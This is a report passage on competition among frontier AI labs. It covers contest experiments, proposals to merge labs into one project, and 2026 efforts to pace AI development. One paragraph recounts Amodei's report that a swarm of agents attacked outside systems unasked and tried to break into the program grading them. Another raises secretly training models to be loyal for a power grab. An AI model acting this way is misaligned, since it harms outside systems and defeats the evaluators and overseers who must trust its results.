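AI development also has less definite goals. A protein has one structure to find, and a trial can show whether a vaccine prevents disease. A second AI model with different strengths may be worth more to customers than a second solution of the same protein. For the same reason, the director of a joint AI project would find it harder to decide which approach had won than the wartime planners did.

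Unlike the chips that companies improved with what they learned from SEMATECH, AI systems increasingly do research themselves. Vipra and Korinek warned that a lab whose models improve themselves could keep pulling ahead. Spillovers could also be larger than in other industries, because scientists in every field can use the models.

None of the measured returns subtracts a risk of catastrophe, and this omission may matter much more for frontier AI than for most products. At the average social return of 57.7%, $10 billion of research would yield about $5.8 billion in benefits a year. If the same research added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $5 billion, nearly as much as a year's benefits.

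## Experiments on contests and on sharing results

In many historical cases, the most promising projects attracted the most rivals, so researchers had to separate the effect of competition from the effect of the project itself. An experimenter avoids this problem by choosing the prize, the rules and the number of rivals. If similar groups behave differently under different rules, the rules are the likely cause. The drawback is that the players are usually individuals competing for small sums.

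### Spending above the equilibrium

In a typical laboratory contest, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on trying to win a prize. It is usually a Tullock contest, where a player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. In 1989 Millner and Pratt ran the first such experiment, in which pairs of people competed for $8. In the Nash equilibrium each would spend $2, but on average they spent significantly more.

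In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) compared 30 experimental studies of contests and found significant overspending in 28 of them. Median spending was 72% above the equilibrium prediction, and in some studies players lost money on average. At the median rate, four labs competing for a prize of 120 would spend a total of about 155, more than the prize is worth, instead of the predicted 90.

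More recently, *Overbidding in Contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) also found overspending in all four versions of an online contest with 222 people, although it declined over the rounds. Much of the broader evidence still comes from the older experiments. For example, *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) looked for differences between cultures using analyses of the same 30 contests.

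Overspending increases with the number of rivals. Sheremeta reports an experiment in which Lim and colleagues found spending 30% above the equilibrium with two players, 61% above it with four and 230% above it with nine. The table applies these rates to a prize of 120.

| Players | Predicted spending per player | Actual spending per player | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 39 | 60 | 78 |
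| 4 | 22.5 | 36 | 90 | 145 |
| 9 | 12 | 39 | 107 | 352 |

Contest theory predicts that players spend less when they have more rivals, because each has a smaller chance of winning. The experimental subjects hardly cut back. If labs behaved like them, merging two of four labs could save much more than the theory predicts.

Not every contest produces overspending. Economists also study tournaments modelled on competition for promotion, in which the best performance wins, apart from some luck. Sheremeta reports that average effort in these experiments is close to the prediction.

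### Why players overspend

Some players probably make mistakes. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four players competed for a prize of 120, so each should have spent 22.5. Players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. People choosing at random would have averaged 30 and 20. Having more money may also have made the first group more willing to spend it, so mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

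In a two-player contest for an $8 prize, the most profitable response is never more than $2, whatever the rival spends, so wrong guesses about the rival cannot explain overspending. Players who overspend must be misjudging their own best choice or pursuing something besides money.

Players also get little feedback to help them correct a mistake. With four players and a prize of 120, someone who spends 45 instead of 22.5 lowers their expected profit only from 7.5 to 3. Players see whether they won, but winning depends heavily on luck, so they need many rounds to notice a loss of that size. *That's the ticket* (Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy, 2019) presented the same contest as a raffle with numbered tickets. Players started with lower bids and moved faster towards the most profitable amount, so part of the usual overspending comes from how experimenters describe the game.

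Some people also enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of contests for a prize of 120, Sheremeta asked players how much they would spend to win a contest with no prize. More than 40% spent something, and they tended to be the players who had spent more in the earlier contests. But they may have been confused, or felt that the experimenter expected them to bid.

Players may also care about doing better than their rivals. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 120, and each tries to maximise the difference between their own profit and the other's. Each would then spend 60 instead of 30, so their combined spending would equal the prize. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of the players in their experiment put some weight on relative profit.

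Sheremeta describes experiments in which players overspent less, relative to the equilibrium, when they shared the prize in proportion to their spending than when a single winner was drawn. This may be because players could see the effect of their choices more clearly and had no outright victory to enjoy. The market for AI models is somewhat closer to the shared-prize version, because several labs have customers at once.

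Communication has a stronger effect. When Cason and colleagues let two rivals talk to each other, the rivals usually agreed to spend almost nothing. That was a pure gain for the players, because the experimenter paid the same prize however little they spent. Labs that agreed to stop spending on research would save money, but their customers would lose whatever the research would have produced.

### More competitors in software contests

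Laboratory contests usually measure spending, but they don't show whether extra rivals lead to better solutions. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studies this using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed mainly against the others in their online "room" of up to 20 people. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each room's work on each problem as a separate contest.

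The researchers did not choose the number of competitors in each room, so this was not a randomised trial. Room sizes varied mostly because the entrants did not divide evenly into groups of 20 and some people who signed up did not appear. People decided whether to appear before they had seen the problems or knew their opponents, so the variation was probably close to random. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms that worked on the same problem and adjusted for differences in the competitors' past performance.

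Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, compared with a typical average of 283. The best score in the room fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Boudreau and colleagues explain that competitors try less hard when they are less likely to win, but each new one brings another chance of an exceptional solution.

The balance depended on the type of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and had a standard solution method. One asked how many playing cards someone must stack to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 answers were correct. Other problems combined several fields, so the best approach was less certain. One, about basketball strategy, drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened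 it, only 47 solved it.

| Effect of one more competitor | Problems from one field | Problems from several fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

The difference between the two types is statistically significant, but the gain of 2.2 points is small and may be due to chance. The result still fits the theory of parallel research and suggests that an additional lab is more useful for finding a new training method than for carrying out a familiar one.

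The strongest competitors might react differently from the rest. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (2017) shows mathematically that some experts may try harder when more people enter, because they expect to need a better result to win. The TopCoder records contain little evidence of this. Scores at the 90th percentile fell by 9.4 points with each extra competitor, more than lower scores did, although low scores had less room to fall.

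Almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors, so the study doesn't show what happens when a fourth lab joins three others. Both effects should be larger in that case. If every attempt were equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, a fourth independent attempt would raise the expected best score from 75 to 80, while a sixteenth would raise it by only about 0.4. In a Tullock contest, a fourth player lowers each player's equilibrium spending by 16%, and a sixteenth lowers it by 6%.

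Boudreau and colleagues also had to infer effort from scores, because every programmer had the same 75 minutes. A lab can respond to competition by hiring researchers or buying chips, which the programmers could not do.

### Sharing work before the contest ends

If rivals could see each other's unfinished work, they could avoid repeating it, but they might also work less or all follow the same approach. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this in a field experiment. They recruited 733 TopCoder members to improve an algorithm for comparing and labelling genetic sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School. The two-week contest had $6,000 in prizes.

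Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the members into three groups with similar skills. One group kept its code secret until the end. In another, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it for scoring. The third worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. All the groups had public rankings, so even the secretive programmers knew how far ahead their rivals were. Frontier labs are in a similar position, because their models' test scores are public but most of their methods are not.

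Each group had the same prize money. In the secret group, all of it went to the five best programs each week. In the open group, half went to the five best programs and half to people whose earlier work the winners said they had used.

| | Secret until the end | Secret for one week, then open | Open throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
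| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced participation and effort. Participants in the open group submitted an average of 3.0 programs each, compared with 6.9 in the secret group, and reported working an average of 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1. If the survey respondents were typical, the open group worked about half as many hours in total as the secret group.

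The open group nevertheless produced the best program. Nearly everyone in that group who submitted a program had read other people's code, looking at 34 earlier programs on average. Their scores tended to rise together as they improved on the leading solutions, while scores in the secret group rose and fell independently. The benefit went mainly to the strongest entries, since the median score was slightly lower in the open group than in the secret one.

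Programmers who could read each other's code tried 30% fewer approaches and concentrated on those that had scored well. They tried fewer partly because they did less work. The open group tried about one new approach for every five programs, compared with one for every twelve in the secret group, though new approaches become rarer as programs accumulate. Each programmer in the open group also tried fewer approaches, which suggests that seeing a successful solution discouraged them from exploring.

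Convergence did no visible harm here because the group settled on a very good approach. On a harder problem, an early success could draw everyone towards a method with less potential, much as in Zollman's simulations of scientists who share results too quickly. Boudreau and Lakhani caution that openness will not always produce better results, and they consider the trade-off between effort and reuse the more general finding.

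The experiment also had only one group under each set of rules. A single talented programmer could have raised the scores of the whole open group, because everyone else could build on that person's work. The group that switched rules halfway provides a partial check. Its participation, variety and best score all fell between those of the other two groups, as expected if openness caused the differences.

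A rule that made labs publish their methods would probably weaken incentives more than this experiment did. The open group's prize rules paid people for work that others reused, but a lab normally earns nothing when a rival adopts its published method. In a dangerous race like the one in Gan's model, weaker incentives would be an advantage. A lab could also leave important details out of a publication, whereas the programmers had to reveal complete, working code to get a score.

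### Whether labs would behave like the players

The size of the stakes matters most for the explanation based on enjoying victory. That enjoyment could explain spending 72% above the equilibrium in a contest for $8 only if winning felt as good as receiving another $5.76. If the feeling is worth a few dollars whatever the prize, it can't explain overspending by billions. It could matter if it grows with the prize, as it might for an executive whose reputation depends on leading the industry. Sheremeta notes that researchers don't know how the value of winning changes with the prize.

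Companies should make fewer simple errors than inexperienced players, since they can hire analysts and take months over a decision. But their problem is harder, because players know exactly how spending affects their chance of winning, while a lab has to guess how much another $10 billion of computing would improve its position. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, modeled players who overestimate the effect of their own effort. In their model, overconfidence raises spending if it is low relative to the number of players and lowers spending if it is high. Greater overconfidence always attracts more entrants.

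Price and Sheremeta found that people spent less in contests when they had earned their money beforehand than when the experimenter had given it to them. A lab's managers mostly spend other people's money, which could make them less cautious. However, investors can refuse to provide more, a check that players in an experiment don't face.

Competition might also eliminate firms that waste money. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, tested this by replacing players who performed poorly. The threat of replacement made competition less intense, and behaviour came close to an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that players using a different strategy could not displace. In a small group, such a strategy favours beating rivals over maximising profit, so it still involves spending more than the Nash equilibrium. Market discipline could therefore reduce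 labs' overspending without eliminating it.

Even if labs spend more than the equilibrium, they may not be spending more than is best for society. Money spent in contest experiments produces nothing, so every extra dollar is wasted, but Sheremeta points out that a planner might welcome extra spending in a patent race because of its spillovers. If a lab's equilibrium spending on a safe and useful discovery is $10 billion and the social optimum is $20 billion, spending 72% more than the equilibrium would bring the lab closer to the optimum. If the optimum is only $5 billion, the same behaviour would raise the excess from $5 billion to $12.2 billion.

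## Proposals for one joint project

If rivalry makes labs spend too much or move too fast, one remedy is to end the rivalry by combining their work in one project. Since 2018, companies, researchers and government advisers have proposed several kinds of joint project, mostly aimed at AGI. The proposals differ most in whether other developers would have to stop, which largely determines how much competition would remain. By late 2026, none had replaced the competing labs.

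### From a promise to a world monopoly

The earliest proposal is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the terms case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Keeping this promise would reduce haste and competitive spending in the final stretch, when both may be most dangerous. It would not prevent duplicated research in the years before, and it would end an independent attempt while the leader might still fail. It would also be hard to apply, because OpenAI would have to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. When OpenAI and Anthropic can catch up with each other within days, as in November 2026, neither has an obvious reason to step aside.

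*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out a new list of commitments that omits this one. OpenAI now expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) treats the omission as the end of the promise. However, the charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company's position is unclear. Altman also wrote that it would be much better for people in general to hold power over AI than for a few companies to do so, which is hard to reconcile with two leading labs joining forces.

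Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much more complete merger. A treaty would give one international organisation the exclusive right to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing. Cloud companies would block large training runs by anyone else, and member countries would refuse to export advanced chips to states that stayed out. The consortium would first build provably safe models that matched existing ones. It would then add capabilities slowly, stopping whenever it could not prove that a model was safe. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same organisation, together with a worldwide cap on computing.

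If the ban held, it would end duplication, the fight for the prize and the resulting haste, and it would leave one source of danger instead of several. It would also end price competition and put all frontier development under one authority. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten labs, each choosing its own scientific direction, though a network would be harder to secure and control.

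The ban would become harder to enforce over time. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a training limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which they said would have to fall as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, the limit would have to fall by a factor of about 23 in three years to keep the same models out of reach, and more and more organisations would own enough chips to break it. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address political feasibility. Companies in both the United States and China were still training frontier models in late 2026, so no such ban was in force.

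### Public projects in Europe and the United States

Another group of proposals is named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where countries share machines that none of them would build alone. The European Commission made the comparison in 2025, when it launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) proposes publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Scientists would get basic access free and would apply for larger amounts of computing. Koukoulopoulos worries that companies keep their strongest models to themselves, as OpenAI did with the one that produced its Navier–Stokes proof, and that they might reuse the unpublished ideas that scientists type into their systems.

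A project like this would leave the private labs in place and add another developer, so it would probably increase duplication. Its benefit would be access on public terms, much as the Human Genome Project made Celera's results free by repeating them. It would reduce duplication only among the universities and governments that would otherwise each build their own system. Because the private labs would keep operating, it would preserve most of the benefits of competition.

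Europe has started to build something more scattered than CERN. According to Koukoulopoulos, the EU is developing a network of "AI Factories" to support research and has invited bids for up to seven much larger "Gigafactories". It has offered up to €10 billion of public money for these and expects at least €20 billion more. These sums are small beside the $200 billion that Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* (Kettmaier, 2026), an opinion piece, defends this kind of scattered arrangement, with a federation of local and regional computing centres instead of a single laboratory.

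The best-known American proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

Despite its name, this programme could leave the labs separate. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies top priority. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the commission had left the details to the executive branch, but that contracts with companies were the only way to do it. Labs working for the same customer could still repeat each other's research unless their contracts required them to share it. Since the programme aims to get there first, it would be more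 likely to increase haste than to reduce it. It would keep several separate attempts, but labs that depended on government contracts would be less able to act as a check on the government.

A narrower project followed. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and members of his administration compared its scale to the Manhattan Project (McKenzie, 2025). It centres on an AI platform built around federal scientific data, and its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, but it leaves the labs separate. Some critics want the government to go much further. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that a technology this dangerous should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Public ownership would make a merger possible, though a government could also own several labs and run them separately.

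### A body modelled on Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, uses a commercial precedent rather than the Manhattan Project or CERN. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Members invested money and received returns, satellite service and free access to the technical information. Outside companies competed for the contracts to develop the satellites. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed some support from allies. Intelsat covered the whole world within five years and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade.

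The United States gave up some control to get a quick agreement. The first treaty was temporary, and the permanent one that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow might be less willing to make that trade.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a detailed plan. The nine founding members would be the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which host essential parts of the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's trained parameters, would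 need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

This plan would end duplication and the race for first place among labs in the member countries. Competition for contracts might preserve some variety, but customers could no longer choose between rival suppliers of frontier models, and countries outside the project could keep racing. The plan was still only a proposal in late 2026. MacAskill and Hadshar claimed only that Intelsat was a promising model if there was going to be a joint project, not that such a project was a good idea. The 2026 note tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, but its author did not plan to take the research further.

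### What a merger frees, and who decides how to use it

Suppose three labs each spend $10 billion a year. Each spends $6 billion on capability research that the other two also do, $3 billion on capability research of its own, and $1 billion on its own safety research. A merged project could do the common work once and keep all the other research. It would need $18 billion instead of $30 billion, which would free $12 billion. The table shows three ways to use that money, counting repeated research only once.

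| In $ billion a year | Total spending | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate labs | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Merged, with the 12 saved | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Merged, with the 12 spent on safety | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Merged, with the 12 spent on speed | 30 | 27 | 3 |

AI develops at the same pace whether the project saves the money or spends it on safety. Saving it frees $12 billion of chips and labour for other uses, while spending it on safety pays for five times as much safety research.

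If the project spends the money on speed, capability research rises by 80%. Progress would speed up by less than that because of the crowding in Jones and Williams's model. If doubling research yielded only 41% more new ideas, progress would be about a third faster, and a model that would have taken 24 months would take 18. The project would do only $4.5 billion of safety research in those 18 months, compared with the $6 billion the separate labs would have done in 24.

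The same merger could therefore multiply the safety research done before a dangerous model arrives by five, or cut it by a quarter, depending on who controls the budget and what they want. Owners who wanted profit would keep the money or spend it on whatever sold best. Hausenloy and colleagues would give their consortium a mandate to put safety before speed, whereas the USCC wanted its programme to win a race. Under Forethought's 2026 plan, the project would start with speed, paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. It would then have a long enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous points.

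A written mandate guarantees little if the people in charge can change it later. The major decisions in Forethought's plan concern models' basic aims, release and use. If the research budget counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could move the $12 billion from safety to speed with its own votes alone.

The $12 billion is also an upper limit, because it assumes that one attempt at the common work is enough. Suppose each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success. At least one of three labs would then succeed 99.9% of the time, while a joint project that tried once would succeed only 90% of the time. A second attempt would raise the project's chance to 99%, which justifies spending another $6 billion if the result is worth more than about $67 billion. The project would then free only $6 billion.

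### One Western project or several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared a single Western AGI project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it very unclear which is better, but their best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A merger would end the race between Western labs, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Governments could slow several labs down by regulating them, and competition has some good effects on safety. Rivals have a motive to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products when customers can tell which products are safer.

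How much concentrated power is worth accepting to avoid a race depends on how dangerous the race is. In Gan's main calculation, going from three racing labs to one cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Anyone who believed that would accept a lot of concentrated power. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, so by their estimate even a perfect merger could lower it by less than 10 percentage points.

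A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, and it could probably get government help with security. If each of three labs had a 10% chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 27%, so a single project would do better if its own chance were lower than that. But it would be a more attractive target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. A theft could also do more harm, because the stolen model would be further ahead of everyone else's. Davidson and Hadshar think that a merger is more likely to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. They also think the government could in principle require several labs to meet the same standard.

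The argument about power is that a merger could concentrate it in a few hands. A merger would remove rival labs, whose staff have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. A single project would have no commercial need to sell its best models, so it could keep them and leave everyone else with weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several labs would. In the worst case, a small group could secretly train the project's models to be loyal to it and use them to seize power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could in practice become a world government.

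Keeping the labs separate does not fully avoid this problem. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of frontier labs with the US president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Each lab head can already decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. A joint project would replace several people who have that kind of power with a single organisation that has much more of it.

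A founding law could limit the project's power by, for example, letting many companies adapt and sell its models, requiring it to publish its risk assessments, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last. A company that treats customers badly loses them to a rival, but a project without rivals would obey the rules only as long as its leaders chose to or someone could force them to. Forethought's 2026 plan proposes ways to force compliance. All the founding members would have switches to shut down the data centres, and at least six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a model. This would protect the other governments from the United States, but would do less to protect the public from the nine governments acting together.

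Some people think a merger is coming anyway because training costs are rising, one lab might pull far ahead, or governments will want control. If they are right, it would be better to design a good project early. Davidson and Hadshar disagree that a merger is coming anyway. Rising costs would reduce the number of labs, but not necessarily to one, since two can survive if the market's revenue is more than double the cost of training. A government could stop a leader from pulling far ahead by making it sell access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also get much of the control it wants through contracts.

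### Competing teams inside one project

Defenders of a merger reply that one project could keep the variety by running several teams, as the Manhattan Project did. In the example with three labs, suppose half of the $6 billion of common work is routine and half is uncertain. The project could do the routine half once and let all three teams attempt the uncertain half in their own way. This would cost $24 billion, including the teams' separate research, and would still save $6 billion.

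But the teams might start to race one another, as Davidson and Hadshar point out. If the team with the best model gets most of next year's budget, each team has much the same reason as a company to hide its results and skip safety checks. Managers can weaken these incentives in ways a market cannot, for instance by rewarding a team that reports a failed experiment promptly. But the more they weaken them, the less the teams will push each other to improve. The teams' independence would also last only as long as the managers allowed it. A company can keep working on an idea that everyone else has dismissed if it can find one investor who disagrees, but a team inside the project would have no one else to ask for funding.

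Davidson and Hadshar suggest a partial merger that avoids some of these difficulties. A central project would do only pre-training and safety testing, and private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. If pre-training were the only work that labs duplicate, this would save the full $12 billion and leave customers with a choice of suppliers. But labs now do much of their work in later stages of training, where the companies would still repeat each other's research and race to release products.

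### How China might respond

A Western merger might lengthen the West's lead over China by pooling chips and researchers, which would give the West time to slow down later. But a joint project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive than separate companies. China might also respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal models, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

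Suppose the West leads China by three months, which is about how far the best Chinese open-weight model lags, and merging the Western labs brings the next major advance forward by four months. If China's pace didn't change, the lead would grow to seven months. If China merged its own labs and gained five months, the lead would shrink to two months, and both sides would have less time to make the technology safe.

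Even a longer lead might not result in more caution. Davidson and Hadshar note that leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Kuiken told Axios that there were risks along the way, but that he would rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government. Someone who holds that view might see any pause as helping China.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect rivals to resort to sabotage as well as speeding up. A state that saw another about to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to disrupt the other's project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because it assumes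 that China would accept permanent inferiority instead of acting to prevent it.

This objection also applies without a merger, because if China fears what American AI could do, it has a reason to sabotage separate private labs too. A merger adds to the danger mainly by making the US government's intentions look more hostile and by putting more of the work in a few places, where one attack could stop it.

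Including China would address the cause of the problem. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion the consortium together. Forethought is more cautious and would invite China to join, but not as a founder. Any country that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. China would have to trust that promise, because it could not outvote the United States.

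China's reaction would also depend on what the project did with the money it saved. A Western project that spent its $12 billion on safety and kept to the old pace would give China little new reason to hurry. From outside, though, a data centre running safety experiments looks much like one training a stronger model, so China might assume the project was speeding up.

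## Proposals to slow down together while labs stay separate

Labs could also end much of the race without merging by accepting a common rule on how fast they develop AI. Support for this idea grew quickly in the second half of 2026, but by December the labs had not agreed on any limit.

A speed limit would do little to reduce duplication. In the merger example, repeated capability research costs the three labs $12 billion a year. If a rule halved the pace, each lab would spread a year's work over two years, and the repetition would still cost $12 billion. But labs would find it harder to gain a lead by spending more, and safety researchers would have twice as long before each new capability arrived.

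Sharing safety findings has the opposite effect. Suppose half of each lab's $1 billion of safety research repeats work at the other two. Sharing would free $1 billion a year, and if the labs spent it on new questions, they would do $3 billion of distinct safety research instead of $2 billion. Capabilities would advance as fast as before. Labs would probably be slower to share safety findings that also make a model more useful, such as a better way to get it to follow instructions.

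### From a staff petition to a training delay

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers, who included senior executives, were not yet asking anyone to slow down, but wanted the tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

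Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why no lab felt able to slow down first. Labs face a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the three-month rush example, where each lab does better by spending but both would prefer that neither did. The day after the statement came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

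*We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that labs had to slow down now. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

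Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, not necessarily in strict order. In the first, each lab would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this straight away. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law might forbid such agreements. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but neither response committed a company to a limit.

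On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also hire an outside auditor to check the controls, and have an independent committee of its board oversee everyone involved.

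None of the four layers limits speed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could reduce some duplicated work on testing methods. The accord created no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

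Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development, and pace the frontier more generally. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

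The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both descriptions can be right, because a delay can hurt one lab a great deal and barely change when the first lab reaches a dangerous capability. If the leader waits six weeks and its nearest rival is two weeks behind, the capability arrives at most two weeks later. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, so it may train a better model in January than it would have in November.

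### Waiting before using a new model for research

Amodei also proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this idea using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

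A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose each model makes research 50% faster than the one before. During a 60-day wait, a lab using the old model does work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations, it loses 120 days. The rule therefore slows a lab more when each new model is a large improvement, which is also when the danger of runaway progress is greatest.

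These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks that the driver should stop and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to 85. The 14-day rule may still be useful as a trial of whether a lab can keep a new model out of its own research and whether evaluators can verify that it has done so.

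### What an agreement would need

For labs to slow down together, they would need a limit that means the same thing in every company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested one based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the piece of text that actually comes next a probability p, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

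where the average covers every piece of a test text. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower score. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity is hard to compare across labs, and a score does not show what a model can do or whether its capabilities are dangerous. The limit would not cover improvements from later stages of training, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

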